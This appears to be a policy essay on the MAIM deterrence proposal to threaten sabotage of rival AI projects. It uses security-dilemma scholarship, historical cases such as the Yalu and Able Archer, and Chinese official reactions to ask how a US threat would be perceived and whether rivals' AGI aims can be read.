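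Ben Buchanan, then a researcher at Harvard, shows that a precise attack on a complicated network is slow, although popular accounts describe cyberattacks as instantaneous. Intruders have to get in, learn how the system operates and keep their access, sometimes for years. A state that might want the option later therefore has a reason to break in now. Defenders have a reason to break in too, because they can learn most about a rival's hackers by watching them from inside the rival's computers. The victim can't easily tell a defensive intrusion from preparation for an attack, since an intruder who can copy files today may be able to destroy them tomorrow. Two states that wish each other no harm, but don't trust each other, will therefore often penetrate each other's systems, and each will see the other's intrusion as a threat.

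One of Buchanan's examples comes from documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA). A group of Chinese hackers code-named BYZANTINE CANDOR by the NSA had been breaking into American networks, and the agency's defenders asked its hacking unit for help. The unit traced the hackers and broke into five of the computers they worked from. There it found the source code of their new tools and information about their future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. Buchanan reports that the NSA used such intelligence to block attacks on American networks. But a Chinese technician who discovered the intrusion would have found American government hackers inside China's computers, with no evidence of their purpose.

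Buchanan compares this to stationing troops in a rival's territory to give early warning of an invasion. The troops might be there for defense, but they would still have invaded. He grants that states tolerate spying much more readily than soldiers, but he worries that a spy in a network can quickly become a saboteur.

Officials have misread intrusions before. In 1998, senior US officials feared that a break-in at military networks meant Saddam Hussein's hackers were about to launch a crippling attack. The culprits were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old who had done it for fun.

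Under MAIM, a target would find it even harder to see an intruder's purpose as innocent. In Buchanan's example, the NSA's purpose was innocent, even if China could not see that. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, advise states to prepare cyberattacks on rival AI projects, so malicious code hidden in a data center really would be there to do damage. At best, the target could conclude that the intruder was ready to wreck the project but had not yet decided to, and examining the code would not reveal whether the intruder had decided. The code would also already be inside the target's data center, whereas a nuclear missile can deter from its own silo thousands of miles away.

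Some scholars think Buchanan overstates the danger. In Nye, Kollars and colleagues' *Roundtable 10-6* (2018), a set of reviews of his book, Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto points out that states hit by serious intrusions had usually done nothing, imposed sanctions or responded covertly. He cites wargames in which American officials and officers avoided cyber operations early in a crisis as too provocative and later as too weak. Lindsay also thinks spies have good reason not to become saboteurs, since a failed attack exposes their methods and ends their access. Another reviewer, Rebecca Slayton of Cornell, disputes the common belief that hackers have a general advantage over defenders. Some networks are much easier to enter than others, and physically isolated ones can be very hard. Buchanan agreed that the balance between offense and defense depends on the two rivals, but replied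 that fear follows what leaders believe about the balance, and that many believe offense has the advantage.

Lindsay's evidence shows that governments can find foreign hackers in their systems without panicking, but his argument about spies probably gets weaker as an AI project approaches the threatener's limit. A spy protects his access because he wants to keep reading files next year. A government that expects its rival to have superintelligence by then has much less need for those files and more reason to use its access to attack. Slayton adds that the longer intruders wait, the more likely they are to lose access, because someone finds them or the victim replaces the system they have learned to exploit. The target's leaders can work this out too, so they would have most reason to fear an intruder as their project nears the limit, which is when the threat is supposed to restrain them.

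Sabotage might also come before any warning, since covert sabotage is near the bottom of MAIM's escalation ladder. A target could discover that someone had been sabotaging its training runs, and only later hear a rival announce that it would disable dangerous projects. The target would read the announcement as a description of a campaign already under way. It would also have little confidence that complying would protect it, because it had been attacked before anyone told it what was required.

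Hendrycks and Khoja want early interventions to communicate "rising discomfort" with the target's activity. They also maintain that MAIM works even if the target cannot identify the saboteur. It is hard to have both, because the people running a project cannot infer from an anonymous fault which work to stop or who wants it stopped. The fault may still make the project slower and more expensive, which could discourage them.

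### Self-defense or aggression?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression." They argue that the state pursuing total dominance is being coercive, while the state threatening to sabotage its AI is trying to preserve a balance of power.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The RAND authors describe a government that decides for itself what another may build and threatens harm to get its way. Hendrycks and Khoja are concerned with that government's reasons for making the threat. A threat can be justified self-defense and still be unilateral and coercive, as the threat to shoot an intruder is.

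The RAND description is more useful for predicting the target's reaction because the target can observe what it describes. Officials can see that nobody consulted them and that the threatener proposes to use force, but not whether its reasons are good. To accept Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, they would have to believe that their own project was a bid for domination and that the threatener wanted only to restore a balance. Leaders who think they are building AI to protect themselves would reject the reply because they would disagree with the first of these claims. The deterrence model similarly assumes that the adversary already knows the defender is not greedy.

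Hendrycks and Khoja give such leaders a good reason to be suspicious. They make the fair point that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that the United States would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. But if Russia would distrust that assurance, it would hardly trust an American promise to use sabotage only against bids for dominance.

They also admit that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as security officials come to understand the stakes, much as nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930, later became normal. If they are right, a sabotage threat may one day look like ordinary prudence, but a government that made one before then would be enforcing a norm that its target had never accepted.

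### The threatener's own project

Ambitious and frightened states would both want to stop a rival from getting superintelligence, so the target can't tell much about the threatener's motive from the threat alone. It should learn more from how the threatener treats its own project. A government that feared an uncontrollable AI would have reason to fear its own, and one that feared a rival's monopoly might accept equal limits if it could check that both sides obeyed them. A government that wanted a monopoly for itself would stop its rival and keep working on its own AI.

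MAIM is meant to be mutual, but its proponents' wider strategy combines deterrence with competition in AI, which Mazarr describes as ensuring that others don't get to superintelligence first. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes the framework as designed to "maintain strategic advantage" and "restrict the ambitions of rivals," as well as to prevent escalation. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from those phrases that the advantage was American. American policy gives a similar impression. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes Washington's approach as maximum acceleration at home and maximum denial of chips and technology to Beijing.

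These invented numbers illustrate how much it could matter whether the threatener exempts its own project. Suppose the target initially sees a 30% chance that the threatener seeks dominance and a 70% chance that it seeks only security. The target believes that 90% of dominance-seekers and 60% of security-seekers would make a sabotage threat in this situation. Of the states that make the threat, it expects 90% of dominance-seekers and 30% of security-seekers to exempt their own project.

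Imagine 1,000 governments that fit this description:

| What the target has seen | Dominance-seekers remaining | Security-seekers remaining | Chance that the threatener seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| It threatens sabotage | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| It also exempts its own project | 243 | 126 | 66% |

This is Bayesian updating, in which each observation shifts a belief according to how much likelier it is under one explanation than under the other. A dominance-seeker is one and a half times as likely as a security-seeker to make the threat, so the threat raises the target's estimate that it faces a dominance-seeker by nine percentage points. The exemption is three times as likely from a dominance-seeker, which makes dominance-seeking the more probable explanation. If the threatener had instead put its own project under the same limit, 27 dominance-seekers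 and 294 security-seekers would remain. The estimate would fall to about 8%, and the target would trust the threatener more than it did before the threat.

The result depends heavily on how common the target thinks such threats are among security-seekers. If it believed that only 10% of them would threaten sabotage, the threat alone would raise its estimate that the threatener is ambitious from 30% to 79%. The change in norms that Hendrycks and Khoja expect would help, because a threat that every cautious state makes is no evidence of ambition. Prior suspicion also matters, since a target that began at 60% would reach 87% after the threat and the exemption.

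Real officials do not have such percentages, and the example leaves out states that are both greedy and afraid. A security-seeking threatener may have a legitimate reason to continue its own project, since it can't verify that the target has stopped, and the 30% figure allows for that. The threatener may well think this reason is obvious, but the target has to consider that it might be an excuse.

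### How China has read American pressure

Chinese officials do not appear to have commented publicly on MAIM, but they have objected to milder American measures. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued its new rule on chips and remote computing. The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions typical economic coercion and accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to suppress China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures to protect the country's "sovereignty, security and development interests" if the United States persisted. Both ministries complained that the rule departed from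 understandings the two countries had already reached. That grievance would make it harder for Washington to get China to believe its promises.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development on safety grounds. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping chip restrictions in place, while acknowledging that a global slowdown would need Chinese cooperation. China's Foreign Ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition." The state-run *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China.

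Amodei had proposed restraint for American companies too, but *Global Times* still treated the essay as essentially a plan for containment. In the numerical example, a threatener that limits itself earns a good deal of trust. The reaction in Beijing suggests that a target may give the threatener much less credit for such limits if the proposal would also keep the target behind.

Public statements are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. A government that resents a trade restriction will call it coercion whether or not it suspects the other side of seeking dominance, and state media have their own reasons to make American safety concerns sound insincere. Still, China does not accept in these statements that security is the real motive, and it has separately accused the United States of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry." Chinese outlets had already presented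 Jacob Stokes's remarks about military strikes in much the same way.

Not all of the Chinese response has been hostile. The Commerce Ministry asked for a return to consultation, and Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defense conference in Beijing in September that the two countries should build a dialogue on AI. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese experts urged the United States to stop viewing technological progress through a "winner-takes-all lens."

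That last complaint fits Mazarr's summary of Chinese thinking earlier in 2026. According to most reports he had seen, Chinese experts did not expect a moment when their country would suddenly fall decisively behind. They saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. An American sabotage threat would show them that Washington did expect such a moment and was prepared to use force to keep China from getting there first.

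## Why do states assume their threats look defensive?

Officials who threatened a rival's AI project out of fear would probably expect the rival to recognize that fear. According to Jervis's 1982 article *Deterrence and Perception*, leaders make this kind of assumption all the time. They know that other governments' intentions are hard to read, but they generally believe their own are clear, especially when they don't want to expand. As a result, they rarely try to see their actions as an adversary would.

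States assume their threats look defensive partly because leaders remember what they discussed and which harsher options they turned down, while a foreign government sees only what they did. Jervis adds that leaders also resist unflattering views of their own conduct. In 1939 Hitler expected Britain to make peace once Poland had fallen, and in 1941 many Japanese leaders expected the United States to fight a limited war and then settle. British and American leaders did not recognize these expectations. Taking them seriously would have meant admitting that their own past behavior could look like a willingness to abandon friends. Asking why a sabotage threat might look aggressive is similarly unpleasant for officials, because they have to read their own country's record as an enemy would.

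Even a friendly government may not see a state's threats as defensive. During a dispute with Japan in 1907 and 1908, President Theodore Roosevelt made the situation sound tense so that Britain would restrain the Japanese. The British decided instead that Washington needed a warning. Charles Hardinge, the senior official at the Foreign Office, wrote that Roosevelt was "playing a very dangerous game" and was lucky to be dealing with people as cool-headed as the Japanese.

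### How fear comes to look like aggression

The assumption does most of its damage when the target responds. Suppose that the United States threatens to sabotage Chinese AI projects, and China responds by preparing to sabotage American ones. American officials might reason like this:

1. We made the threat only to protect ourselves.
2. The Chinese know this.
3. They therefore have no reason to fear us.
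4. Since they are not acting out of fear, they must want to dominate.

The conclusion follows fairly well from the first two steps, but the officials have no evidence for the second. They know their own motives and have assumed that China knows them too.

What officials infer from China's behavior can depend heavily on whether they think their threat frightened it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose they start out thinking that China is equally likely to want dominance or only security. They expect a China that wants dominance to prepare sabotage 80% of the time. They expect a China that wants only security to do so 80% of the time if the threat has frightened it, and 10% of the time if it hasn't. Officials who are sure that China knows they are harmless will use the 10% figure, so discovering the preparations will raise their estimate that China wants dominance from 50% to 89%. Officials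 who are sure that the threat frightened China will stay at 50%, because they think China was equally likely to prepare sabotage whichever it wanted. The first group may be treating a reaction to its own threat as strong evidence that China wants dominance.

Leaders who reach the wrong conclusion tend to keep it. Jervis writes that people unknowingly fit new information to what they already believe, so each new event seems to confirm the belief independently. People also overrate their own judgment. In laboratory studies, when people gave ranges they were 90 percent sure contained the right answer, the ranges contained it only 75 percent of the time. Most behavior is ambiguous enough to fit a hostile image, so a rival cannot easily disprove that image by behaving better, although those who see it as an aggressor often say it could.

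### Psychology, patriotism and faith in pressure

Van Evera's handout for MIT OpenCourseWare offers three explanations for spirals. The psychological one draws on attribution theory, which holds that people often blame another person's bad behavior on character and their own on circumstances. A driver who cuts in because he is late thinks that anyone who cuts in front of him is reckless. In Van Evera's account, leaders underestimate how aggressive their conduct is. They believe the other side forced them into any aggression they admit to, and they assume the other side knows this. When the other side reacts with hostility, they conclude that it knows it is in the wrong and is testing whether they will call its bluff.

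The tendency to explain others' behavior by their character rather than their circumstances may be partly Western. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a US Army War College monograph, reviews experiments in which Americans usually explained ambiguous behavior by the actor's character, while East Asians considered a wider range of causes. Chinese observers might therefore be quicker to recognize an American threat as a response to circumstances.

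Van Evera's second explanation is nationalism. Schoolbooks and public speeches flatter the nation, largely to encourage patriotism and sacrifice. Officials who grew up with them may not know what their country has done to others, so they may see no legitimate reason for others to fear it.

His remaining explanation is that leaders mistakenly believe other states usually give in to threats. A leader who believes this may know that his threat is frightening, but he is wrong about how people respond to it.

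In 2015, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston ran a survey experiment in China on how citizens would judge a leader who made concessions in a territorial crisis. According to *Professor Kai Quek*, a University of Hong Kong page on the political scientist's research, approval rose above the baseline when the leader pledged economic sanctions instead of force, invoked China's peaceful identity, cited the costs of conflict to its development or accepted United Nations mediation. It fell below the baseline only when the leader backed down under American military threats. If Chinese leaders worry about public opinion, a public American threat could make it harder for them to comply, though a private one might avoid the problem.

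Haste probably encourages all of these mistakes. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, and his coauthors Brian Rathbun and Caleb Pomeroy argue that people fall back on the deterrence model when they think intuitively and tend toward diplomacy when they think carefully. Their evidence includes an experiment that put participants under time pressure and an analysis of texts by American foreign policy officials during the Cold War. Officials who thought a rival was weeks away from superintelligence would have little time for careful thought.

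### The Yalu in 1950

After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American-led United Nations forces drove the North Korean army back. In October the UN forces crossed into North Korea and advanced toward the Yalu River, on the border with China. China had warned, through the Indian ambassador in Beijing, that it would fight if American troops entered the North, but officials in Washington largely dismissed the warning as a bluff. A large Chinese army attacked that autumn and had pushed the UN forces out of North Korea by the end of the year.

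When American forces advanced toward the Yalu River in 1950, American leaders had no intention of attacking China and thought everyone could see this. According to Jervis, they did not grasp that China feared what they might do once they controlled North Korea. They believed they were deterring a government tempted by gains, while China's leaders thought they would lose much of the position they had built up if they did nothing. Van Evera classes the advance as a blunder because the Americans did not realize that their army had given China a vital interest in keeping them away from the river.

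The case supports the claim about American beliefs, but better understanding might not have kept China out of the war. The historian Chen Jian argues that Mao also wanted to advance revolution and restore China's standing in Asia. Mao might not have been satisfied even if the American army had stopped well short of the Yalu.

### Able Archer in 1983

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, a regular exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The timing was bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack since 1981. During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for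 Britain, reported that Moscow had been seriously alarmed.

People still disagree about how alarmed Soviet leaders were. A May 1984 American intelligence estimate concluded that they did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990, a presidential advisory board reexamined the evidence and concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger." Simon Miles, a historian who has worked in the archives of the former Soviet bloc, called the episode "the war scare that wasn't" in a 2020 article.

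If Miles is right, Able Archer does not show that a misread exercise nearly caused a nuclear war. But the threatener's blind spot concerns what Americans believed, and President Ronald Reagan's memoirs are good evidence of that. He wrote that he was surprised to learn, over three years in office, that many Soviet leaders were "genuinely afraid of America and Americans." He had always felt that his country's deeds made its good character clear to anyone. His account also shows that a leader can lose this belief while still in office.

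### Does it help to imagine the other side's view?

If leaders fail to see themselves as their rivals do, the obvious remedy is to make them try. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested a simple version of this with parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. They ran the experiments in 2016 and published the results in *World Politics* in 2024.

Abbe describes a study in which Chinese and American respondents considered two conflict scenarios, one set in the South China Sea and the other in Hawaii. Both groups saw their own country's motives as defensive and the other country's as offensive. Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more harshly than Americans judged Chinese intentions, so any East Asian habit of considering more causes did not make them more charitable.

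The experimenters also asked some respondents to consider the other side's perceptions first. The results went in opposite directions:

| | After considering the other side's perceptions |
|---|---|
| **American respondents** | More willing to answer a Chinese de-escalation with one of their own |
| **Chinese respondents** | More inclined to escalate after an American de-escalation, which they took as a sign of weakness |

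This result is a problem for the spiral model's advice to reassure the other side. People who already believe the other side is hostile will imagine hostile thoughts when asked to take its perspective. The Chinese respondents reacted to concessions much as the deterrence model predicts an adversary will. Kertzer and his co-authors conclude that international relations scholars have overstated the benefits of perspective-taking.

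Other experiments in Abbe's review suggest that the effect of taking another's perspective depends on the relationship. In a game where students in Zhejiang province decided how much money to send to a partner, those who took the partner's perspective sent more when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. Perspective-taking can still help in competition, though. In a simulated arms race among Canadians, pairs in which both players took the other's perspective had larger joint gains and more peaceful outcomes.

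Reminding people about the security dilemma doesn't seem to help much either. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed both publics in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, or how the dilemma affects both sides. The prompts did not readily reduce the sense of threat, although theorists expect each of these considerations to ease fear.

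These results come from the public and may not apply to the leaders who would decide whether to sabotage a data center. But in other work, Kertzer analyzed 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists exaggerate the gap between them. In three more experiments, he and other colleagues found that groups were as prone as individuals to several biases linked to hawkish choices, so a committee won't automatically correct its members. American attitudes toward China have also hardened since 2016. The share of Americans who consider China an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024, according to figures Abbe cites, and 71 percent still viewed the country unfavorably in 2026.

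Officials have sometimes done better than the survey respondents. *The empathic foundations of security dilemma de-escalation* (Baker, 2019) draws on interviews with former US officials to argue that their growing capacity for empathy helped reduce tensions with Iran. These officials may overstate their own empathy, but people who deal with a rival for years have a much better chance of learning what it fears than someone answering a survey question.

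### The rationalist objection

Some scholars think this account relies too heavily on psychology. James Fearon argued in 1995 that fully rational leaders can end up at war, because governments can gain by misrepresenting their intentions and cannot bind themselves to keep promises later. Andrew Kydd also assumed rational leaders when he applied game theory to the spiral model. In his account, a leader who knows his country is peaceful also knows that the rival cannot be sure of it, so he makes allowances when the rival takes precautions. But he still cannot tell whether the rival's measures are only precautions, and he cannot prove his own motives by announcing them, since an aggressor would make the same announcement.

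In the numerical example, this leader is one of the officials who stay at 50%. He has avoided the error, but he trusts China no more than he did before he made the threat, and a 50% chance that a rival wants dominance may be enough to make him prepare an attack. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Ramsay and Acharya built a formal model in which states can fail to cooperate even when their misperceptions are minor.

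In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) concedes that a state's behavior alone rarely reveals its motive, because the hope of gain and the fear of loss can produce the same hostile act.

The Korean case shows both the blind spot and the problem of proof. American officials at first thought their intentions were obvious. In mid-November 1950, President Harry Truman said publicly that he had no wish to carry the war into China, but his army was still advancing toward the Chinese border, and he gave up nothing by making the statement. A leader who realizes that his intentions aren't obvious can at least look for a signal that an aggressor would be unwilling to send.

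### The assumption in writing about AI

In December 2024, Responsible Statecraft's *New Years resolution?* criticized the United States and China for assuming the worst about each other's motives and ignoring their own part in the spiral. The commentary was about the relationship as a whole, but writing about AI shows the same habit.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve military superiority while limiting its adversaries' access to chips. One aim was defensive, to keep autocracies from undermining or conquering democracies. But he also hoped the advantage would last, and called the most optimistic outcome an "eternal 1991." Many Americans remember 1991 as the year the Cold War ended peacefully, but for China's leaders it was the year a ruling communist party lost power and its country broke apart.

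MAIM's proponents are more alert to foreign suspicion, but they too describe sabotage from the threatener's point of view, as self-defense. Their escalation ladder also depends on the target reading each step as intended. Jervis warned about policies like this, which require enough pressure to look serious but not so much that the target acts desperately. He thought leaders generally overestimate how precisely they can control that pressure.

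A government can sincerely call its threat defensive and be only partly right. In his article on the Cold War, Jervis gives the example of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Recent scholarship indicated that Nikita Khrushchev wanted them partly for an offensive purpose, to put pressure on the American position in West Berlin. But he wanted that pressure mainly to prop up East Germany, limit American subversion in Eastern Europe and keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. Similarly, if the United States sabotaged Chinese AI to protect a lead it wanted for safety, American officials would talk about safety, but Chinese officials would see a country using force to stay ahead.

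The same assumption appears in Chinese texts. China's 2019 defense white paper says the distinctive feature of the country's defense policy is never seeking hegemony, expansion or spheres of influence. Neighbors in territorial disputes with China do not find this obvious. The Foreign Ministry's complaint about "fearmongering" fits the same pattern, because if American fears are invented, officials in Beijing have no need to ask whether China's actions might have caused them. Some of those officials may understand the fears but have no reason to admit it at a press briefing.

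Jervis thought one would expect every government to have an office that reconstructs how its rivals see the world, and every policy paper to analyze how those rivals would see each option. The British tried something similar during World War II, with some success. Imagining a rival's view can make suspicion worse, so Abbe recommends looking for evidence of what the other side thinks. Officials drafting an American sabotage threat could start with the Chinese coverage of Jacob Stokes's remarks on military strikes.

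## Can a state tell whether a rival's AGI program seeks security or dominance?

A government considering a sabotage threat has to judge its rival's motives, because the threat might stop an ambitious state but provoke a frightened one. American and Chinese officials would therefore each want to know what motivates the other country's AGI program, but neither group is likely to find out with much confidence. Some governments are also both ambitious and afraid, so even a correct judgment of their motives would not settle how to treat them.

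### Four kinds of rival

Jervis's models combine the questions of whether a state is greedy and whether it feels secure. Glaser's 1992 article separates them, giving four types of state.

| | Not greedy | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Secure** | Satisfied, with little reason to threaten anyone | The aggressor of the deterrence model. Threats restrain it, and concessions encourage it. |
| **Insecure** | The frightened state of the spiral model. Reassurance calms it, and threats provoke it. | Missing from both models. Threats restrain and provoke it, while reassurance calms and encourages it. |

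Greed and insecurity both come in degrees, so real states fall between the pure types. Glaser considers the insecure greedy state the most important type that Jervis left out.

If a state would try to expand even if it felt safe, its rivals need some means of stopping it, but whatever they use will also frighten it. Glaser notes that as states become more insecure, they compromise less, behave more confrontationally in crises and have more reason to start a preventive war. A rival that adds to its own strength could therefore find the state harder to deter than before. If the rival holds back, the state is less afraid but sees an opportunity to expand.

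*Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), a later essay by Glaser, suggests that Russia may have invaded Ukraine both because its leaders thought Ukraine should belong to Russia and because NATO's expansion made them feel threatened. If so, the West probably never had a good way to prevent the invasion. Giving up on expansion might have delayed it, but a stronger Russia might have invaded later. Admitting Ukraine to NATO would have made Russia less secure.

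Greed and fear can also reinforce each other. A government may justify its expansion as self-defense and come to believe the justification. Or its neighbors may ally against it, and it may take this as proof that it was in danger all along, forgetting that its own expansion provoked them. Officials of such a government could sincerely call their AGI program defensive.

Sometimes states disagree about whether a goal counts as security or dominance. Suppose American intelligence learned that China wanted advanced AI mainly to win a war over Taiwan. Chinese officials would call this a matter of territorial integrity, because China considers Taiwan part of its homeland. Many American officials would call it aggression, because the United States rejects the use of force to settle the island's status. Glaser says in Foreign Affairs that the conflict over Taiwan is, strictly speaking, about the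 status quo, although a security dilemma makes it worse. Better intelligence about Chinese motives would not resolve that dispute.

### If someone is usually greedy

The political scientist Randall Schweller thinks scholars make too much of the security dilemma. In a 1996 article, he argued that there is no such dilemma when one of the states is greedy, because its neighbors are right to fear it and to arm. If all states wanted only security, and all of them knew it, they would have no reason to fear each other. Since some state usually does want more, true security dilemmas should be rare. Applied to AI, his argument implies that if China or the United States does want to dominate, the other country's alarm is justified and reassurance would be foolish.

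Glaser replied in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that states needn't be greedy to frighten each other, because uncertainty about motives is enough. Even certainty might not help, because a state that wants only security may still start a war if it is frightened. The dilemma would disappear only if each state knew that its rival wanted only security and that its rival was not afraid of it, and Washington and Beijing know neither about each other.

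Restraint is not always a mistake against a greedy state. Glaser agrees that one-sided concessions to a secure greedy state are always misguided. But restraint toward an insecure greedy state may help if it reduces that state's fear more than it increases its opportunities, and only a detailed analysis of the case could show whether it does.

Andrew Kydd's work on the spiral model explains how suspicion can grow between two harmless states. Jervis had considered leaders who were sure that the other side knew they were peaceful. Kydd showed that suspicion can grow even when leaders think this is only possible. In the earlier invented example, some American officials were sure that China knew they were harmless, and others were sure that their threat had frightened it. An official who gives each view an equal chance of being true expects a security-seeking China to prepare sabotage 45% of the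 time, halfway between the 10% and 80% that the other officials used. On discovering such preparations, this official raises the estimate that China wants dominance from 50% to 64%. If a counterpart in Beijing reasons in the same way about the American response, both will grow more suspicious, even though neither has made an error and neither country wants to dominate.

Schweller's objection does affect the starting estimate. Anyone who thinks great powers are usually greedy should begin above 50%. But many people go further and say that a state unsure of its rival's motives must assume the worst. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* calls this a logical flaw, because ignorance is no reason to raise an estimate, and acting on the worst case can lead to needlessly provocative policies.

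### Why the program itself is poor evidence

Jervis hoped that states could sometimes reveal their intentions by the weapons they bought. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI offers few such clues. They compare the major weapon technologies of the past 150 years by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely each technology has spread through the economy. Warships and military aircraft are fairly easy to tell from civilian ones. Nuclear technology has both military and civilian uses, but it occupies a few specialized sites, so inspectors can visit a reactor without learning much about the rest of a country's armed forces. Military uses of AI are hard to tell from civilian ones, and the technology is present almost everywhere.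 Vaynman and Volpe say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where checking on a rival would expose too many of its military and commercial secrets.

They also expect AI to make it harder to tell whether other technologies are civilian or military. One reason is that civilian systems can be converted quickly. Armies quickly turned commercial drones into weapons during the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and a network of drones that monitors crops could become a reconnaissance swarm within hours if it needed little more than new software. AI also removes physical clues. A warship is recognizable partly because it has to house a crew, whereas an uncrewed cargo ship fitted with missile launchers might look like any other cargo ship.

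Governments can sometimes make military and civilian uses of a technology distinguishable again. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, their armed forces had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while their civilian space agencies kept large liquid-fueled rockets above ground because these could lift more. Neither superpower did this to reassure the other, but it let observers tell missiles from space rockets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies could agree to run military AI on separate hardware or isolated networks, or to give it identifying marks that civilian systems lack.

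This remedy suits AI-guided weapons better than AGI. A mark on a missile's software would show that the missile used AI, but it would reveal nothing about a general-purpose model in a commercial data center that could design drugs one day and plan a military campaign the next. Vaynman and Volpe themselves say that the same AGI system could do both kinds of work.

Companies, rather than defense ministries, also set much of the pace. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes in the same volume that fierce competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. A Chinese analyst who saw American laboratories skipping precautions might conclude that Washington wanted dominance whatever the risk, when the companies were mainly trying to beat each other. The opposite mistake is also possible. Vaynman and Volpe expect most breakthroughs to stay commercial and fairly public,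 but warn that a state could hide military work behind this commercial work.

Statements about AGI are not much more reliable. Karl Mueller points out in his chapter that companies and individuals have strong incentives to exaggerate its military potential, because excitement attracts investment, and that the US government has a relatively small voice. Foreign officials could easily mistake an executive's sales pitch about decisive advantage for national strategy. Similar incentives can distort estimates of a rival's progress. Glaser cites a report that, around 1970, American supporters of missiles with several warheads exaggerated Soviet progress on such missiles to strengthen the case for building American ones.

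States often judge whether a rival is greedy by whether its buildup exceeds what safety requires. According to Glaser's essay in Foreign Affairs, China thought that American forces in Asia were already sufficient for their stated purposes, so it took the additional forces in the Obama administration's "pivot to Asia" as a sign of hostility. With AI, nobody can say how much is sufficient. If leaders believe that safety depends on being first, or on never falling more than a few months behind, states seeking security will buy as many chips as they can, just as states seeking dominance will.

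A program started out of fear could still produce dominance. A government might build superintelligence only because it expected its rival to, but once it had the system, it would have the same power over the rival as an aggressor would. Later governments would inherit that power. The rival may therefore decide that the original motive hardly matters.

James Fearon argues in the volume that winning the race to AGI would not let a state reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The attacker could not rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces at random or disconnect its systems from networks. If Fearon is right, even a greedy winner could not safely invade another nuclear power, so it is less risky for states to wait and see what a rival does. Hendrycks and his co-authors take the opposite view. As Mueller emphasizes, leaders' beliefs about AGI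 may matter more for stability than which side is correct.

### Whether good behavior would help

*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains why a state's cooperation is weaker evidence of good intentions when that state is gaining power. A state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while others can still punish it, so its conduct during that time is a poor guide to how it will act once they can't. If a rival whose power was growing accepted limits on its military AI, for instance, others would have less reason to infer that it meant no harm. AGI could be an extreme case, because a government that expected to have superintelligence in two years would lose little by behaving well until then.

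Yoder reports that in formal models of reassurance, the greediest states reveal their aims early because they would rather take what they want at once than wait for a better opportunity. But this result holds only when the state values the prize more than the power it would gain by waiting, and superintelligence might make waiting unusually attractive.

A state that seeks only security may also refuse to cooperate, because the gestures that would best demonstrate its intentions often leave it exposed to a rival whose own intentions it cannot be sure of. Like a promise of restraint, a refusal to open a laboratory to foreigners is therefore weak evidence of whether a state seeks security or dominance.

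Observers also have to work out which dispute an action is about. The United States bargains with China over Taiwan, where it knows the two countries disagree, but it is unsure whether China will uphold or challenge the rules of the world economy. If China built a military AI system for a war over Taiwan, Americans might take it as preparation for something much larger. If China did have larger aims, it could say that the system was only for Taiwan.

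Yoder finds that each of these obstacles is weaker or absent when a state wants to show that it is willing to fight. He argues that reassurance is systematically harder, not that it is impossible. If he is right, a government could convince its rival that it would carry out a sabotage threat more easily than the rival could convince the government that the threat was unnecessary.

### American and Chinese aims

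The available evidence modestly supports the view that neither China nor the United States was sprinting for a monopoly in early 2026. The evidence on China is largely Mazarr's report that experts there stressed putting AI to use, which fits the government's action plan. He wrote that American officials and AI leaders assumed they were ahead and could stay there.

Chinese aims may still not be purely defensive. Mazarr adds that Chinese experts see a long-term advantage in open models, which anyone can download and adapt. These models may be less powerful, but they could help China win a central place in the AI networks that other countries use. A state could want that influence to resist American pressure or to exert pressure of its own.

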